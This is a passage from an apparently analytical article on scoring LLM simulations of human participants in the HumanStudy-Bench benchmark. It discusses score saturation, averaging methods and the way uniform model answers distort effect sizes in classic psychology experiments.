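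This prior gives more weight to small effects than the approximation implicitly does, so finding no difference is weaker evidence against an effect. For two groups of 150, a rough calculation under the three-state formula puts the middle of the scale at values of d from about 0.07 to 0.35. This range is lower than the one under the approximation but about as narrow, so the formula pushes scores toward 0 and 1 with or without the approximation.

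The lowest scores are more sensitive to which form of the formula is used. Under the JZS prior, a simulator with exactly no difference between two groups of 150 would score about 0.11 in the two-state form and about 0.06 in the three-state form. The number of scores below 0.1 can therefore depend on the choice of form, even when the simulated participants' answers are the same.

Liu and colleagues tested whether such choices matter by rescoring all 40 configurations under different settings. Varying the width of the JZS prior from 0.5 to 1.0 barely changed the ranking of configurations (the rank correlation with the default was at least 0.998), and no configuration's average moved by more than 0.0065. Changing the starting odds of an effect from even to 3:1 or 1:3 mattered more, but the rank correlations were still above 0.95 and the largest shift in any average was 0.059. Treating the observed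 direction as certain, or using a different Bayes factor for tables of counts, had a smaller effect.

These results support the ranking but don't test the shape of the distribution. Averages and ranks can stay almost the same while many individual scores cross 0.1 or 0.9. For example, with even starting odds and two groups of 150, the approximate formula gives an absent effect a two-state score of 0.05. With starting odds of 3 to 1 in favor of an effect, the same data give a score of 0.15. If a benchmark had many absent effects, this change could move all the scores below 0.1 out of that range while raising the average by no more than 0.1. The paper does not report the shares of scores near 0 and 1 under the alternative settings, though the rescored data must contain them.

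The randomly generated human replications have a similar limit. Liu and colleagues report only the average PAS, 0.848, and not how many replications scored near 0 or 1, so these replications can't serve as a reference for polarization. The average is also too high if the true effects are smaller than the published ones. With two groups of 150, a published d of 0.5 gives a probability near 1 that there is an effect, but a new sample of people with a d of 0.25 would give a probability of only about 0.38.

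### How earlier versions averaged the scores

The first versions of the benchmark also pushed scores toward the extremes when combining several tests of one finding. Liu and colleagues converted each score with the inverse hyperbolic tangent function, averaged the results and converted back. This amounts to averaging log odds, which puts 0.99 and 0.9999 farther apart than 0.5 and 0.9. A finding with one test at 0.9999 and another at 0.10 got a combined score of about 0.97, compared with an ordinary average of 0.55, even though the simulator failed one of the two tests.

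The current version uses ordinary averages at every level. Liu and colleagues explain that scores near 0 and 1 dominate averages on the log-odds scale. The old log-odds averaging doesn't explain the polarization in the plots of single tests, since those show scores before any averaging, but it does make the scores for whole findings in the earlier papers more suspect.

### A score that keeps track of size

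ECS avoids the saturation because it compares effect sizes directly and never converts them to probabilities. It is Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, a measure of how closely pairs of numbers match, and it multiplies two parts:

ECS = ρ × C

C = 2σₛσₕ / (σₛ² + σₕ² + (μₛ − μₕ)²)

The first part, ρ, is the ordinary correlation between simulated and human effects. It measures how well the simulator reproduces the pattern of large and small effects seen in people. The second part, C, measures calibration by comparing the averages (μ) and standard deviations (σ) of the two sets of effects, and equals 1 only if both match.

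If three human effects are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, a simulator that doubles each of them has a perfect correlation, but C is 0.36, so its ECS is 0.36. With large enough samples, it would score almost 1 on PAS for all three effects. A simulator that produced the same values as the human effects in reverse order (1.2, 0.8 and 0.4) would have an ECS of −1 and could again get nearly perfect PAS scores.

ECS can also be read as 1 minus a ratio. The ratio is the average squared gap between simulated and human effects, divided by the average squared gap expected if the two sets kept their averages and spreads but were unrelated. An ECS of 0 therefore means that knowing the human effect on a test doesn't help predict the simulated one.

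GPT-5 Nano has the best ECS, 0.292. Its C is about 0.96, so the weak correlation accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. Its squared errors are about 71% of what unrelated effects would produce. Results were similar in an earlier round. Across all configurations, calibration ranged from 0.35 to 1.00, but no correlation exceeded 0.31, and ECS tracked correlation more closely than it tracked calibration. In the revision of the first paper, Liu and colleagues also removed each study in turn and found that the overall ECS stayed between 0.160 and 0.195, so no single study is responsible for the low score.

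Noise in the human data does not explain such low values either. The imaginary human replications reached 0.972, and even a harsher method in the revision, which compared two noisy versions of every human effect, gave 0.928.

These results limit how much the scoring formula can explain. If simulators got the effects roughly right and PAS only exaggerated small deviations, ECS would be high. ECS is low, so the simulators get many effects wrong, though the formula can still turn a smooth spread of those errors into two clusters.

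However, ECS cannot show whether the effects themselves fall into two groups. It is one number for a whole set of tests, and the same 0.29 could come from a smooth spread of errors or from a mixture of near-perfect matches and total misses. Because ECS depends on squared differences, a few very large effects can also dominate it. Such effects occur when simulated participants give nearly identical answers, a separate cause of polarization that comes from the models' behavior.

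### The case for a score that saturates

Whether a study replicates is close to a yes-or-no question. A researcher who pilots a study with simulated participants often just wants to know whether people will show the effect. The difference between a d of 0.8 and one of 1.2 is irrelevant for that purpose, so a score that ignores it still measures what the researcher wants to know. The average PAS is then the expected share of tests on which simulated and human data lead to the same conclusion.

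PAS polarizes scores less than comparing significance decisions would, since that comparison would make every score exactly 0 or 1. In a dissertation on Bayes factors, Ly describes them as refining the decision to reject or not reject, because they return a graded amount of evidence. PAS keeps part of that gradation but loses most of it at the extremes, where Bayes factors of 1,000 and 100 million both come out at about 1.

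Some scores saturate far more. In the revision, Liu and colleagues tested whether the simulated effect sizes differed from the human ones by more than chance, combining the evidence from all twelve studies. Every simulator failed, with p below 0.001. The result is correct, but it can't be used to rank the simulators because it is the same for all of them.

This defense supports the score better than it supports some of the claims based on it. A user who needs to know how often a simulator leads to the right conclusion can rely on PAS even though it saturates. But a saturating score can't support the claim that simulators "either closely replicate a human effect or miss it almost entirely," which is about their behavior. A simulator can score high with an effect five times too large, or low with an effect in the right direction that needed a larger sample to detect.

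The defense is also weaker for simulated participants than for human ones. Money and time limit human samples, so it makes sense to ask what a study of a given size would conclude. A researcher can add simulated participants for a fraction of a cent each, and with enough of them even a d of 0.05 becomes near-certain evidence of an effect. The benchmark's fixed sample sizes prevent anyone from raising a score this way, but they also make the score depend on how many people psychologists chose to recruit decades ago.

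### Separating the formula from the models

The most direct comparison would use effect sizes before the software converts them to probabilities. A researcher would divide the simulated effect by the human effect for each test and plot the ratios. Two clusters, one around 0 and another around 1 or higher, would mean that simulators tend to either reproduce an effect or miss it. A single broad hump would mean that the formula creates the second peak.

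The published plots provide only limited evidence. In an early draft, simulated effects for Claude Haiku 4.5 with the role-play instruction were more widely spread than human ones, and the correlation between the two was 0.31. Liu and colleagues described that spread as "flatter and wider", which sounds more like one peak than two. But the plot covers only one configuration and shows the effects themselves, not their ratio to the human effects.

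A second comparison would estimate how much polarization the formula produces by itself. The researcher would replace a configuration's simulated effects with random draws from a single bell curve with the same average and spread, keep every test's sample size and human result, and recalculate PAS. Repeating this many times would show what shares of scores to expect below 0.1 and above 0.9 if the distribution of effects had only one peak. Any excess over those shares would come from the models. A few enormous effects could widen the bell curve and make the formula's influence look larger than it is, so this calculation should accompany the plot of ratios, not replace it. Neither needs new simulations, because the benchmark stores every simulated answer.

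Running the same configurations with ten times as many simulated participants would also help. The participants' typical answers should stay about the same, and so should the average effect sizes. If many scores still moved from the middle toward 0 or 1, the formula would be the reason. At the benchmark's reported prices, the runs would cost roughly 100 dollars for the most expensive configuration and a few dollars for the cheapest.

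## What an average of polarized scores says and leaves out

Most people who consult a benchmark look at one number per model, which for HumanStudy-Bench is the average PAS. When scores are polarized, this average is roughly the share of effects that a simulator reproduces, but it doesn't show which ones. It also depends heavily on the averaging method. For two scores of 0.9 and one near 0, the arithmetic mean is 0.60, but the method that HumanStudy-Bench first used gives 0.04.

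### An average as a share of effects

If every score were exactly 0 or 1, the average would be the share of tests with matching conclusions. With scores in between, it is the expected share if each score is a correct probability of agreement. This holds even when the tests are related.

Polarization makes the actual share of matches more predictable. Simulators A and B from the first example both average 0.50 on ten tests, but A's scores are all near 0 or 1, while B's are all 0.50. If the tests are independent, A has a 76% chance of matching people on exactly five of them, compared with 25% for B. Someone who only wants to know how often a simulator is right therefore learns more from an average of polarized scores than from the same average of scores near 0.50.

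The share is weighted, however, because each of the twelve studies counts equally, no matter how many hypotheses it tests. A simulator that perfectly reproduced the minimal groups, prisoner's dilemma and bargaining studies and scored 0 on everything else would average 0.25, with 4 of the 45 hypotheses right. One that perfectly reproduced only the beauty contest, representativeness and false consensus studies would have the same average with 17 right. GPT-5 Nano's top average of 0.589 therefore doesn't mean that it reproduced 59% of the hypotheses.

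Such weights depend on how someone happened to divide the material. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many AI benchmarks on one scale, has the same problem, because arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two similar halves essentially doubles its weight.

### Equal averages from different successes

Benchmark results start as a table with a row for each system and a column for each problem. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) points out that averaging a row assumes that its results are commensurate. They aren't for a researcher planning a study of bargaining, because a simulator's success with personality traits doesn't make up for its failure with money.

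Two simulators with the same average may succeed on the same tests or on different ones. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, each with demographics, both average 0.539. If all their scores were 0 or 1 and every test had the same weight, they could both succeed on anywhere from 8% (0.539 + 0.539 − 1) to 54% of the tests. At 54%, the second simulator succeeds on no test that the first fails. At least one of them is right on every test if the overlap is only 8%, but the researcher would still have to know which one to believe.

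In the revision of the first HumanStudy-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues report the same average score, 0.352, for Gemma 4 with a blank description and Grok 4.1 Fast with a backstory. Gemma scored 0.11 in cognition and 0.48 in strategic interaction, while Grok scored 0.38 and 0.27. The choice between them matters a lot in both domains, but a researcher who compared only the overall averages would not see this.

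An average also hides how decisive each result is. Three scores of 0.66 have almost the same average as 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. A larger simulated sample might settle all three tests in the first case, but in the second it would probably just confirm two successes and a failure.

### Averaging log odds

A benchmark's designers have to choose an average at each level. *What are the best systems?* (2022) distinguishes combining items into a task score from combining task scores, and notes that the mean is the usual choice for both. In the revision, Liu and colleagues combined tests into findings, and findings into studies, with the log-odds average described earlier. They used an ordinary mean only to combine studies into a score for the whole benchmark.

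The inverse hyperbolic tangent (arctanh) in that method produces log odds because, for a score S,

arctanh(2S − 1) = ½ ln(S / (1 − S))

S / (1 − S) is the odds of agreement, and averaging the logarithm of the odds is the same as taking their geometric mean. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99, and a score of 0.01 has odds of 1/99. For the scores 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, the product of the odds is 99, its cube root is 4.63, and converting back gives 4.63 / 5.63 = 0.82. The ordinary average is 0.66, close to the two successes out of three that most people would count.

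| Three test scores | Ordinary average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.000001 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

In the last two rows, the simulator succeeds on the same two tests and clearly fails the third. Only the strength of the evidence for the failure differs. The ordinary average barely changes, because a score can't fall below 0 and 0.01 is already close to 0. Log odds have no lower limit, so they drop from −4.6 for a score of 0.01 to −13.8 for 0.000001, while each score of 0.9 contributes only 2.2. One extreme failure therefore outweighs two ordinary successes, and one extreme success can likewise cancel several failures.

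This method handles polarized scores badly, and strong human evidence makes the problem worse. Under the two-state formula, a simulator's log odds on a test can't go beyond the log of the human Bayes factor in either direction. That limit is about 11.4 for Knobe's chairman story and about 2.9 for the lieutenant story, so the chairman story can move the combined score about four times as far, although both stories test the same idea. Liu and colleagues had rejected weighting studies by their precision because one study with high statistical power could dominate the benchmark. Their averaging let the tests with the most evidence dominate within a study in much the same way, but no study could contribute more than a twelfth of the total because the last step was an ordinary mean across studies.

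A score of exactly 1 has infinite log odds, so the software must also cap scores, and the choice of cap can determine the result. Suppose a simulator gets 1 on one test and 0.01 on two others. The log-odds average is 0.32 with a cap at 0.999 and 0.82 with a cap at 0.999999. The ordinary average needs no cap and is 0.34.

Liu and colleagues justified the arctanh step by saying that it stabilizes variance. It does that for correlation coefficients, whose sampling error shrinks as they approach −1 or 1, but 2S − 1 is a rescaled probability, not a correlation between two samples, so this justification doesn't apply. A better defense is that several tests of one finding are evidence about the same thing, and the normal way to pool independent evidence is to add log Bayes factors. That would make sense for deciding whether a simulator shows a finding at all, but not for estimating how often the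 simulator agrees with people, which is how the benchmark now interprets its averages.

### Rankings that changed between versions

Gemini 3 Flash with demographics led the 40 configurations in the revision, with an average of 0.531. GPT-5 Nano with a backstory leads the current version with 0.589, up from ninth. GPT-5 Nano with a blank description rose from 32nd to seventh, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with a backstory fell from 11th to 38th. The rank correlation between the two published lists is only about 0.38, whereas rank correlations stayed above 0.95 in all the team's checks on PAS's prior assumptions.

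The conclusion about mixing models changed even more. A mixture uses one of the ten models, picked at random, to produce each set of answers. Liu and colleagues reported averages between 0.27 and 0.37 for the mixture, depending on the participant description, while single models averaged 0.397 (p = 0.009 for the gap). They concluded that mixing adds noise within each experimental condition without strengthening the difference between conditions. In the current version, the mixture averages 0.522 and beats nine of the ten models. It leads the average single model by 0.060, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.142. The mixture may therefore be no better than the average single model, but the results no longer suggest that it is worse.

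The averaging method could produce such a reversal without any change in the simulated answers. Suppose a single model's participants nearly all answer alike, so that it gets 0.9999999 on one test and 0.03 on two others. A mixture gives more varied answers and gets 0.95, 0.95 and 0.03. The single model scores higher when the average is taken on the log-odds scale (0.96 to 0.69), but the mixture scores higher on the ordinary average (0.64 to 0.35).

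One score in the revision suggests that something like this happened. With a blank description, the mixture scored 0.01 in cognition, while its ten models scored between 0.11 and 0.59. An ordinary average would be that low only if the mixture failed almost every test in four studies. If the scores were averaged on the log-odds scale, a few extremely close to 0 could bring the average down that far.

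But the change can't be attributed entirely to the averaging, because the scored hypotheses changed too, and the mixture may do better on the current ones. Other results had changed before the averaging did. In the first paper, social psychology scored 0.29 below cognition after each domain was adjusted for the strength of its human evidence. In the revision, which used unadjusted scores and a slightly different set of studies and models, it scored 0.08 above. Rescoring the current 45 hypotheses with the old averaging would show how much each change contributed.

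Benchmarks in other fields are also sensitive to such choices. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that Gemma 4 scored 45.7% on one benchmark when software extracted the model's written answers and 86.6% when software compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. The audit also found that "accuracy" covered all questions in some tasks and only valid answers in others. Both are percentages, so an average of them doesn't show the difference.

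### Changes that cancel out

Averages are most misleading when researchers use them to judge a change. In an invented example, a simulator scores 0.95 on five tests and 0.05 on five others. A researcher then adds a detail to the participants' descriptions. Two of the successes drop to 0.05, two of the failures rise to 0.95, and one other failure rises to 0.15. The detail has reversed the result on four of the ten tests, but the average has only gone from 0.50 to 0.51, so the researcher concludes that the detail makes no difference. Adding backstories in HumanStudy-Bench similarly left the average almost unchanged while individual scores shifted in both directions.

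Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recommends reporting two numbers side by side:

net change = average of (new score − old score)

instability = average of |new score − old score|

In the example, the average gain over all ten tests is 0.19 and the average loss is 0.18. Net change is the difference between them, 0.01, and instability is their sum, 0.37, so a reader who has net change and instability can work out the average gain and loss. Reynolds computed both measures on a dataset in which researchers had added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model and a benchmark, the median size of the net change was 0.0068 and the median instability was 0.0678, ten times as large. The pairings share questions and related models, so Reynolds treats them as one dataset, not as 32 confirmations.

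If the simulator misses an effect both before and after the change, that effect adds 0 to both numbers. A report on changes therefore still needs to include the scores themselves, so that readers can see these persistent failures.

Random differences between runs partly cancel in a net change, but they always add to instability because it averages absolute changes. Instability will therefore be above 0 even if the new description does nothing. To guard against this kind of noise, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 benchmark questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the difference was statistically significant and the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points. When they shuffled the model labels at random 1,000 times, the procedure produced almost no false changes.

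The average on hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, yet 6% of the problems became reliably harder for the model while 17% became easier. The average for following instructions fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, although 6.7% of the items improved. All nine comparisons showed both gains and losses. The percentages don't carry over to simulated participants because the comparisons used questions with right answers rather than effects in human data. The same method can be used for simulated participants, but it took 135,000 queries here.

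### Reporting more than the average

A table with a row for each effect and a column for each configuration preserves the most detail. It shows which effects a simulator reproduces, where two simulators overlap and which effects every simulator misses. For HumanStudy-Bench, the table would have 45 rows and 40 columns. That makes 1,800 scores, which are too many to read but easy to search or sort as a data file. The team already publishes item-level scores as a colored grid.

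*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) shows how to condense such a table by counting how many of 134 submitted systems solve each task in a programming benchmark. It also found that some tasks separate the full field of systems from 2023 to 2025 very well but don't distinguish the top ten at all. A count of how many simulators reproduce an effect similarly depends on which simulators are in the table and will go out of date as models change.

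The main risk of the table is that researchers will pick out flattering cells. If each of 40 configurations had a one in ten chance of scoring above 0.9 on some test by luck, about four would, and a researcher who chose one of those would probably see it do worse in the next experiment. The table also requires someone to supply more detailed data than an average does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relies on averages because results for individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks.

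The current HumanStudy-Bench paper reports the shares of scores above and below stated cut-offs in a single sentence. Researchers should fix these cut-offs before seeing the results, because they are arbitrary and a trivial move from 0.11 to 0.09 changes the count. They should also keep different kinds of failure separate. Xu and Wu distinguish "practically equivalent" items from "inconclusive" ones, and between 8% and 25% of the items in their comparisons were inconclusive. For simulated participants, the useful categories would be an effect in the human direction, a reversed effect, good evidence of no effect, and too little evidence to tell. Combining the last three makes it impossible to distinguish a simulator that would mislead a researcher from one that needs a larger sample.

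A plot of the full distribution avoids cut-offs. With a few dozen tests, a researcher can draw every score as a dot, and readers can see whether there are two clusters. Dots also avoid the smoothing that makes peaks hard to count in other plots. A separate plot for each configuration takes up space, but pooling all 40 into one plot mixes simulators that fail on different tests. Even separate plots don't show which effect each score belongs to unless the researcher labels the dots.

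The last option is a curve showing, for every threshold t from 0 to 1, the share of tests that score at least t. In HumanStudy-Bench, about 69% of scores pass a threshold of 0.1 and 25% pass 0.9. A perfectly polarized simulator would produce a curve that is flat between the two ends. If a simulator always scored 0.5, the curve would stay at 100% up to the middle and then drop to 0. The curve needs no bins or smoothing, and if all tests count equally, the area under it equals the average score, so readers can see both the average and the distribution behind it.

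The curve also shows when the choice of average matters. If one simulator's curve is never below another's, that simulator does at least as well under any average that rises when scores rise, including the log-odds average (again with equal weights). If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on which average is used. In the invented comparison of a single model with a mixture, the curves cross because two thirds of the mixture's scores are above 0.9, compared with one third of the single model's, but only the single model has a score above 0.99.

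Crossing curves are inconvenient for a leaderboard because they don't put the simulators in a single order. Most readers would also need the curve explained, and, like the average, it doesn't show which effects got which scores. A benchmark could print the curve next to the average and release the table of scores by effect as a file. Both use scores already computed, so neither requires simulating more participants.

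## Individual answers: how uniform responses make effects vanish or explode

Polarized scores can come from the scoring formula or from the models. The main explanation in the models is that simulated participants often answer too much alike. Human groups usually split when choosing between two options, but if everyone in each simulated group picks the same option, two groups can only match exactly or differ completely.

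### The framing problem with identical answers

In the disease problem from the framing study, 72% of people chose the certain option under the gain wording and 22% under the loss wording. Cohen's h measures the gap between two shares, p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

The formula stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a move from 1% to 5% counts for about three times as much as a move from 48% to 52%. The human shares give an h of about 1.05. A simulator that always picks the certain option has an h of 0, and one that always switches to the gamble when the wording changes has the maximum h, π (about 3.14). Because PAS saturates, the first simulator scores close to 0 and the second close to 1, even though the second's effect is about three times as large as the human one. Adding participants wouldn't bring either h closer to 1.05, since every new participant would answer like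 the others.

Milder preferences can also make an effect vanish or explode when answers become more uniform. The table starts with the human shares and those of an invented simulator that leans toward the certain option under both wordings. It then shows the result of making each set of answers more uniform by raising the odds of the certain option to the tenth power.

| | Certain option, gain wording | Certain option, loss wording | h |
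|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 22% | 1.05 |
| People's shares, made more uniform | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 3.12 |
| Invented simulator | 85% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Invented simulator, made more uniform | over 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.26 |

The same change triples one effect and cuts the other by more than half. With 150 participants per group, the invented simulator's original effect is highly significant. After the change, two or three participants gamble under the loss wording and none do under the gain wording, a difference too small to be significant. The outcome depends on whether the more popular option is the same under both wordings.

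Ratings on a scale behave a little differently, because Cohen's d depends on the spread of individual answers. If simulated participants all give nearly the same rating, even a meaningless difference can produce a large effect. For example, when the standard deviation is a tenth of a point, a difference of a tenth of a point gives a d of 1. This could partly explain why the models in Cui, Li and Zhou's reruns so often produced significant results where people had shown none.

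### The answers behind the HumanStudy-Bench scores

Most HumanStudy-Bench configurations favored the certain option under both wordings, which fits the always-certain simulator but doesn't prove that the answers were uniform. If 95% of answers favored that option under one wording and 80% under the other, the description would still hold, and h would be 0.48. If 60% favored it under both, the answers would be quite varied, yet h would be 0. A missed effect is therefore weak evidence of uniform answers, much weaker than an enormous effect.

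Knobe's chairman story produced a large effect in humans and a much larger one in simulated participants. Among humans, 82% answered "intentional" for harm and 23% for help, an effect size (h) of 1.26. The simulated medians that Liu and colleagues report are 95.7% and 0%, which give an h of 2.72. A median of 0% means that in at least half of the configurations, no simulated participant said the chairman had helped intentionally.

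Effects can also shrink without disappearing. In the campus drinking study, the median simulated gap was 0.63 points, compared with 1.71 in people. Whether the simulated gap counts as too small can depend on the unit. It is 37% as large as the human gap in points, but if the simulated gaps varied only a quarter as much from participant to participant as the human ones, it would be about 1.5 times as large in standard deviations.

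Identical answers make the standardized effect infinite or undefined. Liu and colleagues compared effect sizes only when they were finite, so their finding that simulators exaggerate effects more often than they understate them could leave out some of the most extreme exaggerations.

Their mixture of ten models offers a rough check on the uniformity explanation, because mixing should restore some variety. The mixture beat nine of the ten single models on effect sizes too, but its ECS of 0.192 was still far below the 0.972 of the imaginary human replications. Mixing also averages out the different mistakes of different models, so variety may not fully explain the mixture's advantage over most single models.

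### An early case: GPT-3.5 and Many Labs 2

Researchers ran into extreme uniformity soon after they began simulating participants. Many Labs 2 was a large project that repeated published psychology studies with thousands of people. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, reran 14 of its studies with GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. They couldn't run their preregistered analyses for six of the studies because at least 99% of the answers to a central question were the same. They called this the "correct answer" effect, since the model answered questions about taste, politics and morality as if they had one right answer.

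In the eight remaining studies, GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the original findings, or 37.5%, while the human participants in Many Labs 2 had reproduced four. Counting the six unanalyzable studies as failures would lower GPT-3.5's rate to 3 in 14, or 21%. That would be slightly harsh, because in one of them, about sacrificing one person to stop a runaway trolley from killing five, GPT-3.5's answers differed in the same direction as people's. It approved of diverting the trolley in 36% of its answers and of pushing a man in front of it in none.

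| Experiment | People in Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Would travel to another store for a discount on a cheap item, or for the same discount on an expensive one | 49% and 32% | 100% and 100% |
| Rate an expensive scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat that costs more | d = 0.78 | d = 9.25 |
| Expect to be called on in class more when unprepared than when prepared | d = 0.18 | d = −2.49 |
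| Overestimate how many others would handle a traffic ticket as they would | d = 0.95 | d = 1.27 |

The discount effect vanished because every simulated participant traveled in both cases. The scarf effect was twelve times its human size, which would mean that GPT-3.5's individual ratings varied only a twelfth as much as people's if its average ratings differed by the same amount as theirs. The effect for unprepared students was also very large, but in the opposite direction from the human effect. Only the traffic ticket effect was close to its human size.

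The uniform answers didn't always reflect a stable preference. When the political options ran from liberal to conservative, 99.6% of the runs identified as strongly conservative. When Park and colleagues reversed the order, 99.3% identified as strongly liberal, because GPT-3.5 nearly always picked the last option. Six of the nine uniform answers they checked held up when they reversed the options. The answer about pushing the man also stayed at 100% when they gave each run a random age, race, religion and education.

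Later models do better on significance tests. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects in large-scale reruns, and 46% to 63% of interactions, in which the size of one effect depends on a second factor. The reruns used different experiments than Park's, so these percentages don't measure the improvement precisely. Models still exaggerate, too. Hullman and colleagues note that models overestimated human effects in two large collections, one of 156 experiments and one of 70.

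### Matching tests but not distributions

A significance test uses only a summary of the answers, so a simulator can pass it even if its distribution of answers is very different from the human one. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, reran nine experiments on business decisions with 11 models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. Their human data came from a project in which several teams had repeated each experiment. They counted a hypothesis as reproduced if the simulated effect was in the same direction as the human one and had a p-value below 0.01. With 11 models and 13 hypotheses, there were 143 attempts, of which 99 succeeded. The largest Llama model reproduced 12 of the 13 hypotheses.

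Zhang and colleagues then compared the full distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In one experiment, participants played a manager deciding how many units of a product to order before knowing the demand. For a high-profit product, the order that maximizes expected profit is 225, and people tend to order less. Ten of the 11 models reproduced this bias. But people's orders varied widely, while in the four strong models that Zhang and colleagues plotted, orders clustered on a few values. Across the 11 models, the distance from the human distribution ranged from 28 to 108 units, and GPT-4's was 85.

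The best order for the low-profit product is 75 units, and people tend to order more. GPT-3.5 passed both tests even though it ordered almost the same amount of each product, an average of 147 units of the high-profit one and 144 of the low-profit one. The tests compare each average with the best order for that product, 225 or 75, and don't compare the two averages with each other. Uniform answers can therefore either reproduce a published effect or miss it.

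Zhang and colleagues attribute the distances mainly to a lack of spread rather than wrong averages. Their plot supports this for one condition of the ordering experiment, but the explanation doesn't hold everywhere. In an auction experiment, a Qwen model's bids averaged 91% of the item's value, compared with 73% for people at one of the replication sites. The prompts also told the models to maximize profit, which may have made their answers more alike.

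A good match on averages can hide the same problem. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a 2010 survey in which 52 Koreans in their twenties chose instant noodles under 12 different promotions. The data were never public, so the answers were probably not in the training data of the ten models they tested. Qwen3-VL-8B came closest to the average number of packs people bought, with a mean error of 0.73 packs per promotion, but the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of its answers and the human answers was 1.81 packs.

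Two simple baselines help interpret that distance. The first ignores the promotions and always predicts the combined human answers from all 12. Its distance is 0.64, lower than any of the ten models'. The second assumes everyone buys the average human quantity for that promotion. It has no error on the averages, but its distance is 2.67. Eight of the ten models fall between the two baselines, and seven of those are closer to the second. The first baseline is hard to beat because the promotions changed people's purchases only modestly, so the models might compare better in a survey with stronger effects.

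The survey also asked whether people would buy any noodles. In four of the models, every simulated participant said yes under every promotion. Human participants said yes about 95% of the time, so these models were off by only about five percentage points on average. But their uniform answers couldn't show any difference between promotions.

The models did much better at predicting which brand people would choose. The best one, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was off by an average of 5.5 percentage points per brand, and its choices correlated at 0.96 with people's choices across brands and promotions. Moon and colleagues suggest the models did better because the prompts made the links between brands and promotions clear. Another likely reason is that each simulated participant received a real respondent's stated preferences, such as 50% for one brand, 30% for another and 20% for the third. Those preferences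 differed between respondents, which would have kept the answers varied.

### How training narrows the answers

Part of the uniformity may come from instruction tuning, which turns a language model into an assistant by training it to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly. Before this tuning, the base model has learned only to continue text, and it does that badly if it gives almost no probability to things people often write. Instruction tuning instead rewards the model for concentrating on one good answer, even if many people would give another.

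*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by comparing 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. A model scores 100 if its predicted distribution of answers matches the human one exactly, and 0 if its prediction is no better than giving every option an equal share. The best of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed and lowered it where they were most divided. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, scaled from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (answers are evenly spread). The benefit of tuning fell steadily as entropy rose and disappeared at about 0.8. The correlation was −0.942, but they calculated it from the averages of 25 groups of questions, so the correlation across single questions is probably much weaker.

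With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%. Human answers to the disease problem have an entropy of 0.86 under the gain wording and 0.76 under the loss wording. For the chairman story, the entropy is 0.68 for harm and 0.78 for help. These classic experiments are therefore close to the point where instruction tuning stops helping.

The loss from narrower answers is smaller than the gain from following instructions better. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning directly added 6.46 points on average, while lower entropy in the answers subtracted 1.74. But they asked the tuned models to state percentages for a whole group, which is closer to forecasting than to simulating participants one by one. The tuned models did worse when Hu and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model. The harm might therefore begin at lower levels of disagreement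 when simulated participants answer individually.

Having a model reason before answering has no consistent effect on how closely its answers match people's. Moon and colleagues found that reasoning made the simulated distributions less like the human ones, and they suggest that a written justification commits the model to one answer. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning usually brought the largest Llama model closer to people, with some clear exceptions. In SimBench, a reasoning budget changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by only about a point.

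### Which answer they agree on

Uniform answers can explain why simulated effects are extreme, but not which ones match the human effects. If everyone in each group gives the same answer to the disease problem, both groups may choose the certain option (h = 0), both may gamble (h = 0), they may differ in the same direction as people do (h = 3.14), or they may differ in the opposite direction (h = −3.14). Only the third result would score well.

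Models may agree because they choose whatever answer is objectively best, but that would explain only some of the results. *Aher, Arriaga and Kalai's* early simulations included tasks with factual answers, and *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites research in which agents with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical optimum than to what people did. A simulator that chose this way would miss biases such as framing, where the two versions describe the same outcomes and a consistent reasoner would choose the same option in both. Choosing the best answer can't explain why GPT-3.5 exaggerated the preference for the scarf, which is also a bias, or why its political answers depended on the order of the options.

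Researchers could use the stored answers in HumanStudy-Bench to test more directly how much uniformity matters. For each test and configuration, they could compare the spread of the simulated answers with the PAS. If uniformity is the main cause of polarization, scores near 0 and 1 should come mostly from tests with very little spread, and scores in the middle from tests with more varied answers. Researchers would also need to compare tests with similar sample sizes and equally strong human evidence, since both affect the score regardless of how the simulated participants answer. Even a clear result would not explain why one uniform set of answers scores near 1 and another near 0. To find out, researchers would need to change one feature of an experiment at a time and see whether the simulated participants change their answers.

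## Changing the prompt, the persona or the name of the experiment

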